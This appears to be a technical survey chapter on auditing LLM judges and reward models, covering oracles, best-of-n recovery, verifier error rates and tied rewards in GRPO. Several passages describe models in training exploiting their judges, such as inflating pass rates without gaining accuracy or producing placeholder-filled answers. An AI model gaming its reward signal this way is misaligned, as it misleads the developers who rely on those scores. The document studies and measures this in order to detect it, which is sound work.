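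The second limit matters for *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The paper's oracle is a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from Reddit votes on stories and agrees with those votes on 79% of new pairs. In seven of eight settings, the oracle rated story-writing models trained by judges that answer directly above those trained by judges that reason first. But the judges came from the same model family as the oracle and learned from its labels. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it preferred the direct-answer side 42 times, close to an even split. In one of the seven settings, 94% of the stories from the winning side opened with the same line.

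### Changing only the judge

A system that selects with a judge can perform badly because of the judge, because all the candidates are poor, or because the selection procedure wastes its comparisons. To separate these causes, researchers run the same procedure on the same candidates twice, once with the judge and once with an oracle. Any shortfall that remains with the oracle is due to the candidates or the procedure, and the difference between the two runs is due to the judge.

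*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) ran this comparison for a method that chooses the best prompt, the instruction a model receives before every question. In each duel, the model answers the same question under two prompts, and the judge picks the better answer. An algorithm directs the duels towards pairs that are promising and still uncertain. The current leader is the prompt that beats the most others.

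The experiment used a fixed set of 20 prompts with known accuracy for each of several multiple-choice reasoning tasks. The algorithm ran once with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and again with an oracle that always chose the more accurate prompt. With the oracle, it found the best prompt by round 4. The table gives the true rank of the prompt that led under the Llama judge, and how often each of two judges picked the correct answer when the two prompts being compared produced different answers.

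| Task | Leader's true rank with Llama | Llama-3.3-70B correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking seven objects as they change hands | 2 | 89% | 98% |
| Working out who is lying | about 2.5 | 85% | 99% |
| Naming a shape from drawing commands | 6 to 8 | 59% | 87% |

On the first two tasks, the Llama judge is nearly as good as the oracle. On the shapes task, it does little better than chance at picking between two answers, and more rounds do not help. It still beats choosing a prompt at random, which would give an average rank of 10.5.

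A rank doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by relying on the judge's choice. In a related comparison, Wu and colleagues chose prompts from the same pools either by the judge's verdicts or by accuracy on labelled questions. For the shapes task, the judge's choice scored 59.8% on new questions and the label-based choice scored 71.2%, a loss of 11.4 percentage points. For the task about liars, the loss was 3.7 points. On a navigation task, the label-based choice scored one point lower than the judge's, presumably because selecting with a finite set of labelled questions also sometimes yields the wrong prompt, so gaps of about a point mean little here.

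Replacing Llama with Claude, a stronger judge, improved the method's results most on tasks where Llama had judged poorly. On the shapes task, the method scored 59.8% with Llama judging, below the 65.0% of an earlier method that also needs no labels. It beat the earlier method with Claude judging, at every judging budget Wu and colleagues tried.

In the 20-prompt comparison, the oracle's final choice is a fair target for any judge, but its speed is not. The oracle's verdicts reflect which prompt is better overall, while even a perfect grader of single answers would need more duels because the worse prompt sometimes produces the only correct answer. The gap between the judge and the oracle also depends on how the procedure uses the judge's verdicts. When two prompts lead to the same answer, this judge compares the reasoning instead, which it does less reliably on some tasks. Giving those verdicts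 less weight often improved the same judge's final choice.

### Reading a fallible reference judge

Where no answer key exists, a developer can check the judge against a stronger one, called a reference judge, though it also makes mistakes. The reference judge should come from a different model family than both the judge and the models being graded. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured their own family's answers. Using a reference judge from another family removes this favouritism, but the two judges can still make some of the same errors. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

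The reference judge then needs checking against human labels that played no part in choosing it or adjusting its prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, one judge prompt reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 cases used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full suite of 54. (A later section covers how far a judge can reduce the number of labels needed.)

Wu and colleagues used both checks for open-ended questions, where Llama had guided the search for prompts and also scored the results. They had four other judges, from three other model families, rescore the same outputs. Under these judges, the new method led its rival by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.18 under Llama. Ten people then compared the two methods' outputs on 20 examples where Llama had scored the two differently, and on average 87% of them preferred the output that Llama had scored higher.

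During training, the change in the gap between two judges is more informative than its size. Let $Q(t)$ be the true average quality of the answers after $t$ training steps. Suppose the judge's average score is $J(t) = Q(t) + b_J(t)$ and the reference judge's is $R(t) = Q(t) + b_R(t)$, where the $b$ terms are their biases. Then

$$J(t) - R(t) = b_J(t) - b_R(t).$$

Quality cancels out of the gap between the two judges' scores, leaving only the difference between their biases. If both biases are constant, the gap is constant too, and the two curves rise and fall together even if one judge is more lenient. A change in the gap therefore means that at least one bias has changed.

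Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use this argument to detect overoptimisation. They trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded a set of test answers. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points over the run.

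The fall in the reference score is better evidence of a problem than the widening gap, because a judge's bias may not shift every score by the same amount. Suppose one judge credits every criterion that an answer meets and a stricter one credits only half of them. If the true share of criteria met rises from 40% to 80%, the gap between their scores grows from 20 to 40 points, although neither judge has changed and nothing has gone wrong. But both scores rise in this case, and a fixed difference in strictness cannot make one fall while the other rises.

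The argument fails if both judges share an error that grows, because their biases then rise together and the error can't be detected from the gap between the judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school mathematics against its own verdicts, with its reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, so measuring the full gap between pass rate and accuracy required the answer key.

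Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. Yue and Vance trained models to answer or say "I don't know", and strict judges from four laboratories tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers of this kind. Models trained on the vote's verdicts then stopped naming 85% to 95% of such capitals that they had known. Two judges given the same rubric will also both miss whatever it leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's.

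A reference judge can also fail if it is biased for or against the style that selection favours. If training makes answers longer and the judge penalises length, its score falls even when quality is steady. If it rewards length, its score can hide a real decline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone cannot rule this out, and they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports their interpretation but does not prove it.

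A more direct check is to have people label some answers from early in training and some from late, then compare the reference judge's errors on the two sets. With 200 labels at each point and an accuracy near 80%, the change in accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so this check will detect only a large shift.

### What a human vote measures

A single vote records one person's preference, and another person may disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites human agreement of 81% on MT-Bench and 66% in Chatbot Arena. Assume for simplicity that every pair of answers splits voters in the same proportion, with a share $v$ preferring the more popular answer. Two voters then agree with probability $v^2 + (1-v)^2$, which is about 0.66, the Chatbot Arena figure, when $v$ is 0.78. At that value, a judge that always sided with the majority would match only 78% of single votes. A judge that sided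 with the majority on 90% of pairs would match $0.9 \times 0.78 + 0.1 \times 0.22$, or 72%. When this second judge disagreed with a vote, the voter would be in the minority about seven times in ten.

Disagreement on single items therefore mixes voter noise with judge error. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and a judge labeled whether a model had held its position or given in. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases. That is plausible, but only 30 items had labels from both people, and similar kappa values do not show that the judge errs on the same items that divide people.

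More votes on each pair reduce the noise. With $v = 0.78$, the majority of five votes picks the more popular answer 93% of the time, and the majority of eleven picks it 98% of the time. Kohli used the majority of 100 annotators, which leaves almost no voter noise except where opinion is nearly even. For a win rate, one vote on each of many pairs is enough because the noise averages out over the pairs. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 1.6 points. More votes do not remove a taste that most voters share, such as a liking for a confident tone.

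### Matching the oracle to the question

| Question | Cheapest adequate oracle |
|---|---|
| Does the judge pick correct final answers or working code? | An answer key or tests, with an audit of rejected answers |
| Does it recognise sound reasoning, evidence or advice? | Expert labels on a sample |
| Does it order models as users would? | One vote on each of many pairs |
| Does it pick the answer that most people prefer? | Several votes on each pair |
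| Is a model in training exploiting it? | A key if one exists; otherwise a reference judge from another family, checked against human labels early and late in training |
| How do its size, training data or known faults affect selection? | A large reward model declared to be the truth |

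## Testing a judge at picking the best of several answers

Before relying on a judge for best-of-n, a developer can have it pick answers for a sample of prompts where an oracle has scored every candidate. The oracle's scores show how much the judge's choices improve quality and how much perfect choices would have improved it.

### Running the audit

1. Draw a few hundred prompts at random from the intended use.
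2. Sample $N$ answers to each prompt from the model that will be used, with the same instructions and temperature. $N$ should be at least the largest $n$ under consideration.
3. Obtain an oracle score for every answer.
4. Have the judge score every answer, with the prompt and scale it will have in practice.
5. For $n$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to $N$, work out the average oracle score of the judge's choices, and report it with the recovery, top-1 accuracy, within-prompt correlation and tie rate.

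Recovery is the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{oracle}} - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

The three $Q$s are the oracle scores of the judge's choice, a random answer and the best answer in each set, each averaged over all prompts. If a random answer averages 0.50, the best answer 0.80 and the judge's choice 0.563, recovery is 0.063/0.30, or 21%. Recovery is zero for a judge that only matches chance and negative for one that does worse. The averaging has to come before the division, because a prompt whose answers are all equally good would otherwise cause a division by zero.

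Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best of $n$ answers. A near miss counts as a failure, and random picking scores only about $1/n$, so top-1 accuracy usually falls as $n$ grows, even when the chosen answers are getting better. The tie rate over all pairs needs to be reported alongside the share of prompts on which two or more answers tie for the top score, because only ties at the top affect best-of-n.

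One set of $N$ answers is enough for every smaller $n$. Sort the answers from the lowest judge score to the highest, and let $O_{(i)}$ be the oracle score of the answer in position $i$. That answer wins a random subset of size $n$ if the subset contains it and takes its other $n-1$ members from the $i-1$ answers below it. The expected oracle score of the judge's choice is therefore

$$Q_{\text{judge}}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, O_{(i)}.$$

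(If the judge ties several answers, each takes the average oracle score of the tied group.) Sorting by the oracle's scores instead gives $Q_{\text{oracle}}(n)$. Suppose that four answers to one prompt, in the judge's order from worst to best, have oracle scores of 40, 60, 80 and 50:

| $n$ | Judge's choice | Best answer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 57.5 | undefined |
| 2 | 61.7 | 68.3 | 38% |
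| 3 | 57.5 | 75.0 | 0% |
| 4 | 50.0 | 80.0 | −33% |

This judge orders most pairs correctly but overrates one mediocre answer. That answer is often absent from small subsets, but at $n = 4$ the judge always picks it.

The number of prompts the audit needs depends on how precise the answer must be. In an audit of 5,000 prompts, Landesberg estimated recovery at 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. With oracle labels for a random tenth of those prompts, the estimate was 23.2%, with an interval from 17.3% to 29.1%, still precise enough to show that the judge was weak. Landesberg computed the intervals by resampling whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Choosing prompts at random gave less noisy estimates than labelling mainly those on which the judge's top two scores were close, even though one might expect labels to be most informative there.

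### An audit on Chatbot Arena prompts

The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and each had four answers. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs that the judge tied | 67% |
| Correct order among pairs that neither judge nor oracle tied | 68% |
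| Top-1 accuracy (chance is about 25%) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The overall correlation mostly reflects differences between prompts, which account for 81% of the variance in the oracle's scores and 74% in the judge's.

Ties caused much of the loss. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the judge mostly ruled out some of the weaker answers, and the choice among the rest was random. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, but the small number of levels is probably not the main problem. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 54.9% with a 20-level scale and 57.6% with a continuous one. The real judge gave similar answers the same score even though finer scores were available.

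In the joint normal model described earlier, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, so it would be 27% here. This rule was roughly right for the five other judges that Landesberg tried on 500 of the prompts. Their within-prompt correlations were 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and their recoveries were 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19%, respectively. But the rule failed badly in another test, where GPT-5.2 supplied the labels and GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but a recovery of only 2%.

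Asking the judge to compare answers directly seemed to help a great deal. On 7,000 pairs, pointwise scores tied 59.8% of the time and had a recovery of 21.1%. Pairwise verdicts tied 3.9% of the time and had a recovery of 61.2%. Where the pointwise scores had tied and the oracle had a preference, the pairwise verdicts were right 78.5% of the time. (The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which makes both recovery figures somewhat flattering.)

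The gain did not carry over to a stricter best-of-4 test in which the judge compared every answer with every other. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% for pointwise scores and 12.3% for pairwise verdicts, which also used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 79.8% and 68.6%. These samples are too small to show that pairwise judging is worse, but they show that a good result on pairs does not guarantee a good result on sets of four.

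The candidates also differ from those in ordinary best-of-n, which all come from the same model and instructions. Here, two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama. A judge can score well on this set partly by recognising which set-up tends to write better answers, which doesn't help in ordinary best-of-n. Landesberg ran a pilot with four samples from a single model, and recovery was 2.2%, but the pilot covered only 24 prompts. If recovery varies as much from prompt to prompt as in the main audit, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way.

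### What served as the oracle

Landesberg describes the oracle scores only as reference labels released with the answers, though a remark in an appendix implies that people made them. But the data closely resemble those in the earlier *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which collected answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts from what appear to be the same Llama set-ups. Its oracle was GPT-5, and its judge was the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. If the later audit reused these labels, its 21% measures agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people.

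It would also be unclear which model was the judge. If the judge was GPT-5, its scores were being compared with its own earlier ones, and a correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low for that. GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 on the 500-prompt sample, and GPT-5 had a recovery of 79.8% in the small best-of-4 test. The main audit's correlations of 0.47 and 0.27 are much closer to GPT-4.1-nano's 0.49 and 0.29 against GPT-5.2's labels. Perhaps the pointwise scores in the main audit were GPT-4.1-nano's, though neither paper says so. In that case, some of the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% could come from a stronger judge rather than the pairwise format.

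Noise in the oracle's labels makes recovery look too low. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score each answer once, at a temperature of 1, so a second run would have given somewhat different labels. The answer with the highest label is likely to have got it partly by luck, which inflates $Q_{\text{oracle}}$. The judge's average is unaffected because the judge did not choose by the labels. Suppose quality and noise are both normal and contribute equally to the variance of the labels within a prompt. The standard deviation of the labels is then $\sqrt{2}$ times that of quality, which makes the apparent gain from perfect selection $\sqrt{2}$ times the true gain. A true recovery of 30% would show up as 21%.

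Landesberg found the same general pattern without relying on these labels, using 512 competition mathematics problems with 32 answers each and an objective answer key. The judge's scores correlated moderately with correctness (0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts), but selecting answers by those scores recovered only 30% of the available gain. The exact figure of 21% and the size of the pairwise improvement are much less certain than the general finding.

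### Selection with a known error rate

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how quickly selection gets worse when a verifier gives wrong verdicts. Hou sampled 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from OLMo-2-0425-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, and used a program to check each answer against the answer key. Hou then reversed a randomly chosen share of the program's verdicts, or replaced the check with one that looked only at the answer's format. The recovery column is calculated from the published accuracies.

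| Way of choosing among 32 answers | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at random | 0.209 | 0% |
| Majority vote | 0.455 | 44% |
| Perfect verifier | 0.772 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 | 57% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 0.287 | 14% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 0.211 | 0% |
| Format check only | 0.213 | 1% |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time loses nearly half of the possible gain. Most of the loss comes from hard questions, where drawing many samples ought to help most. By the formula given earlier for judges that only accept or reject, this verifier can reach at most 32% accuracy on a question that the model solves 5% of the time.

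The format check fails for a different reason. In a separate test with the same prompt, about 94% of this model's answers were well-formed, so nearly every answer passes the check and the choice among them is left to chance.

Majority vote picks the most common final answer among the samples, so it needs no judge. Here it scores 17 percentage points higher than the verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed. Comparing this verifier only with random choice would show a real improvement, but not that majority vote works better. Majority vote requires answers that can be matched with one another, such as numbers, so it can't be used for essays or most open-ended chat.

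The audit should also include the first sample, which is what a user would get without selection. When all samples come from one model under the same settings, the first sample has the same expected quality as a random choice, and the average quality of all $N$ answers estimates it with less noise. But a developer who gives up best-of-n can also lower the temperature. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable next token, the untrained model solved 42% of a separate set of GSM8K questions with a single answer, which is twice its accuracy at temperature 1 and well above best-of-32 with the 30% verifier. The question sets differ, but the gap is large enough that the audit needs a single answer at temperature 0 as a baseline.

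Hou reversed verdicts at random, while a learned judge tends to make the same mistake on similar answers. If many wrong answers to a question share a flaw that the judge misses, most of them will pass, and drawing more samples will not help. The table therefore shows the effect of a given error rate when errors are independent, and a learned judge with the same error rate could do better or worse.

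### Reading the curve of quality against n

The main plot should show the average oracle score of the judge's choices against $n$ on a logarithmic axis, along with the curve for perfect selection and horizontal lines for the baselines. Recovery is a poor guide to the best $n$ because the possible gain also grows with $n$. Suppose a random answer scores 0.50. At $n = 4$, the judge's choice scores 0.56 and the best answer 0.70, so recovery is 30%. At $n = 32$, the judge's choice scores 0.58 and the best answer 0.86, so recovery falls to 22% even though users receive better answers.

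If the curve is still rising at the largest $n$ tested, more samples help, but the gain must be weighed against the extra compute. Each doubling of $n$ doubles the compute needed to generate the answers and, with pointwise scoring, to judge them. The curve may not keep rising beyond the range tested, because larger samples may include a rare type of answer that the judge overrates.

If the judge's curve and the curve for perfect selection are both flat, the extra samples contain no better answers, and the developer should reduce $n$ or improve the model. If only the judge's curve is flat, the samples contain better answers that the judge fails to pick. When many prompts have ties at the top, the developer can try pairwise comparisons among the tied answers or average several scores for each answer. But breaking ties helps only as far as the judge can distinguish the answers. On 500 prompts,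 Landesberg found that averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, while accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot help, because the same answers win.

A falling curve means that the judge picks worse answers from larger sets than from smaller ones. The immediate remedy is to keep $n$ at or below the peak. Because random variation can create a peak, the developer should choose $n$ on half of the prompts and measure the quality at that $n$ on the other half. Reading the answers that win only at large $n$ often reveals what the judge overrates, such as length or a confident tone. The developer should repeat the audit after changing the judge or its prompt, because the new version may have a different weakness.

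The average curve can hide opposite trends on different prompts, as it did for one reward model in Yano and colleagues' experiments. Some of these cases will show up if prompts are split into easy and hard by the average oracle score of their answers, with a separate curve for each group.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Public benchmarks for judges cost far less than an audit and are useful for drawing up a shortlist. As noted earlier, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n performance well, but a developer cannot use it to determine how much a judge's selections will improve answers to their own prompts, or at which $n$ the improvement will stop.

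The benchmark's candidates may be much easier to tell apart than several samples from one model. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answer to each set of four, the same judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it had become no better at separating the four original answers. In a separate test with four answers per prompt, pointwise scoring had a recovery of 86.7% on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2 and 31.8% on the competition mathematics problems. Pairwise judging also depended on difficulty, with an accuracy of 94.1% on pairs the oracle scored far apart and 66.3% on close ones.

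Judges' rankings can also change between benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which records human preferences; JudgeBench, which tests whether the judge can identify the objectively correct answer; and the original RewardBench. Eleven judges moved by four or more places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three.

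Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the 21 judges scored similarly on MT-Bench. Their Cohen's kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, so neighbouring places differ by less than 0.01 on average, and small errors can reorder them. JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. A fall from 5th to 20th there reflects a real weakness at recognising correct answers, which would matter to a developer selecting solutions to mathematics problems but might not matter to one selecting friendly chat replies.

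Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts can't replace an oracle either, because a judge can repeat its errors too. Norman and colleagues ran the judges several times on the same pairs, and Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly. But both showed position bias. When each pair appeared in both orders, a judge without this bias would have picked the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5.

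A best-of-n audit is weak evidence of how well a judge will work as a reward in training. Hou trained the same small model for 80 steps with the faulty verifiers as rewards. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from training with the perfect verifier, while best-of-32 had kept 57%. With the format check, two runs kept 30% and 16%, while selection had kept almost nothing. The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on a single training run with the perfect verifier, but the difference between training and selection at 10% reversals is large. Random reversals do less harm in training because correct answers still earn more on average. If a share $\epsilon$ of verdicts is reversed, the average reward is $1-\epsilon$ for a correct answer and $\epsilon$ for a wrong one. Training scores thousands of answers, so errors in single verdicts partly cancel,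 while best-of-n has only one verdict on each candidate. Systematic errors don't cancel this way, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. In the runs with the format check, 97% of answers ended up in the required format, but accuracy rose far less than with the perfect verifier.

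## Telling a saturated judge from answers that are equally good

When a judge gives nearly every answer the same high score, it may be missing real differences, or the answers may be equally good. Sixteen answers to an easy arithmetic question may all be correct, and a judge is then right to give each one 10 out of 10. The same judge might also give 10 to sixteen summaries of a contract when half of them leave out the termination clause. The developer should sample fewer answers to the arithmetic question but fix the judge for the contract summaries, because breaking those ties at random can pick a summary that omits the clause over one that includes it.

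The judge's scores alone show how much they bunch together. To find out why, a developer needs oracle labels or answers with known defects.

### Looking at the scores

The simplest test is to plot a histogram of the scores and check what share are at the maximum. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They trained a model to write reasoning for programming problems, which a second, fixed model then turned into code. In one version of the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded the reasoning against a written rubric, and its score formed part of the reward. It gave the maximum to 573 of 600 samples logged during training, and the mean score was 0.990. The other 27 samples must have averaged about 0.78. The rubric allowed scores from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so the scale was not too coarse.

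Excellent answers could also produce such a histogram. A quick check is to have the judge score answers from a clearly weaker model. If these also score near the maximum, the judge is too lenient.

A varied histogram doesn't guarantee that the judge can separate answers to the same prompt either, because the scores may differ only between prompts. The next test therefore counts ties within each prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for the groups of answers that a model writes in training. The reward tie rate is the share of pairs in a group with identical rewards, averaged over all groups. The group uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. In the paper's example, six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs tie (53.6%), but the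 group is not uniform. Landesberg's judge had a reward tie rate of 67%.

A judge that gives continuous scores rarely produces exact ties, so it makes more sense to count the pairs whose scores differ by less than a small tolerance, such as the typical change in score when an answer is lightly reworded.

### Checking the tied answers

The third test is to get oracle labels for a random sample of the tied answers. With an answer key, the developer counts the tied groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Without one, two people can each pick the better answer of every tied pair, without seeing the other's choice. If the answers really are equally good, the two people will agree only half the time. Suppose instead that a share $d$ of the pairs differ in quality, and that each person picks the better answer of such a pair with probability $a$. They then agree with probability

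$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d\,(2a-1)^2}{2}.$$

Suppose two people agree on 62% of the tied pairs, and each picks the better answer with probability $a$ = 0.8 when there is one. Then $d$, the share of ties with a real difference in quality, is 0.67. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the agreement is 2.4 points, so 62% is clearly above chance. But the estimate of $d$ depends on the assumed $a$, and the two people may also agree because both like longer answers.

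The labels have to cover the answers that the judge will have to compare. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a language model served as the judge of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft on the left half of a pad. Before training, the judge preferred a left landing to a right one in 98% of test pairs. But early in training almost every attempt ended in a crash, and the written descriptions of the attempts left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. In all five training runs, every attempt crashed through the end of training.

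In the fourth test, the developer takes an answer with a top score, plants a known defect in a copy, and has the judge score both. Han and colleagues made thousands of such copies, though they used them to train a judge, not to test one. A language model rewrote correct reasoning to introduce one type of flaw, such as an arithmetic slip, a dropped case, a confusion of units or an unsupported jump. In some copies of the mathematical reasoning, it replaced useful steps with filler. These copies averaged 235 words, compared with 50 for the originals, so a judge that prefers longer text would fail on them. The test should also include copies with harmless rewording, because a judge that marks down every edited answer has not detected the defect.

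A judge that gives the flawed copy full marks has missed the planted defect. A judge that marks the copy down may still miss the differences between real answers, because the planted defect may be much easier to notice. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, recovery tripled although the judge was no better at separating the other answers. The most useful defects to plant are those that the oracle found among the tied answers.

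The two tests together point to different conclusions:

| Oracle finds differences among tied answers | Judge marks down planted defects | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The answers are about equally good |
| No | No | The answers are about equally good, but the judge might not notice if they were not |
| Yes | Yes | The judge detects some defects but misses or cannot express the differences that matter here |
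| Yes | No | The judge is too lenient or lacks the knowledge to find the defects |

### When summaries all score near the top

Real cases often mix the two explanations. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose a summarisation model for the software company ServiceNow, but their judge's scores barely separated the candidates. On 445 contracts, eight models' average scores for avoiding hallucination (invented content) were within 0.002 of one another on a 0-to-1 scale. The range was 0.025 for understandability and 0.057 for faithfulness. On public collections of research papers, government reports and patents, five models each averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 for avoiding hallucination, and their overall scores on any one collection differed by at most 0.41 points. Scores were similarly close in a test in ten languages.

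Some of this bunching may be accurate. A separate fact-by-fact check of the contract summaries rated 95% to 100% of the facts faithful, depending on the model. The models apparently invent little, although the judge's near-perfect hallucination scores hid whatever differences remained.

As an alternative, Fahimi and colleagues have GPT-4.1 read each source once and list its facts, the questions it answers, and the attributes of the people and things it mentions. GPT-4.1 also marks each fact and question as a main point or a supporting detail, and then checks which items each summary preserves. The score for facts is

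$$\frac{\text{main facts kept}}{\text{main facts in the source}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{supporting facts kept}}{\text{supporting facts in the source}}\right).$$

A summary that keeps 8 of 10 main facts and 10 of 40 supporting ones scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A similar formula applies to questions, and the score for attributes is the share preserved. On the contracts, the models' averages covered a range of 0.32 to 0.48 on these three measures.

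A wider range does not by itself mean that a measure distinguishes models better, since multiplying every score by ten would also widen the range. The original judge's completeness scores already had a range of 0.18. The new measures for facts and questions mostly widened the gaps between the eight models, which they put in the same order as those scores did, except that two models tie after rounding.

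It is also unclear whether the new measures reward what readers want. On a second internal dataset of screenshots from bug reports, human-written summaries scored below those of seven of the eight models for facts and below those of all eight for questions. The models may be better at this task, or the measures, which penalize supporting details, may be penalizing useful ones. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared the measures with people's preferences. A convincing test would have readers choose between summaries that the original judge scored almost equally.

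### What ties do to training

In GRPO, a group whose answers all get the same reward has zero advantages and teaches the model nothing. A partly tied group still produces an update, but the update may be wrong. In the group with rewards of 0.8 (six times), 0.6 and 0, the mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation 0.263. Suppose that the six tied answers have true qualities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55, and that the judge scored the other two correctly:

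| True quality | Judge's reward | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.56 | −2.36 |

The answer with a quality of 0.55 is below the group's average, so training should make it less likely, but instead training reinforces it as strongly as the best answer. The model still learns to avoid the worst answer, but it doesn't learn how to turn a decent answer into an excellent one.

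*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge that was accurate on a fixed test bank but much less useful in training. The paper's judges, called Probes, add a small classifier to a frozen language model. The classifier was trained on labels from GPT-4o and uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. On the test bank, the 8-billion-parameter Probe scored 0.864 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Probe scored 0.835.

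Each Probe then supplied the rewards for training the same 4-billion-parameter model, with four answers to each question. GPT-4o graded the trained models on 100 new questions. The model scored 0.232 before training, 0.506 after training with the 8B Probe and 0.643 with the 1.7B Probe. Training with an ordinary 8B judge, which writes out a verdict on each criterion, gave a score of 0.594. The 95% intervals for the two Probes barely overlap (0.432 to 0.575 and 0.573 to 0.708), but they account only for the choice of questions, not for differences between training runs.

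Xie and colleagues suspect that the 8B Probe was saturated. They examined eight groups of four answers per judge from step 800, the checkpoint they evaluated, and found that the 8B Probe gave almost constant rewards within every group, while the 1.7B Probe's rewards varied more. GPT-4o's average of 0.506 makes it unlikely that the 8B Probe's rewards were constant because the answers were all excellent. However, eight groups are very little evidence, and each Probe was scoring answers from the model it had trained. The model trained with the 8B Probe may have learned to write answers that this Probe overrates, in which case the constant rewards would be partly a result of the poor training rather than its cause.

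The harm may also have come from noise. A Probe's probabilities seldom tie exactly, and GRPO magnifies even tiny differences. If the 8B Probe's remaining differences were mostly random, training would have pushed the model in random directions.

### Fewer ties do not always mean better training

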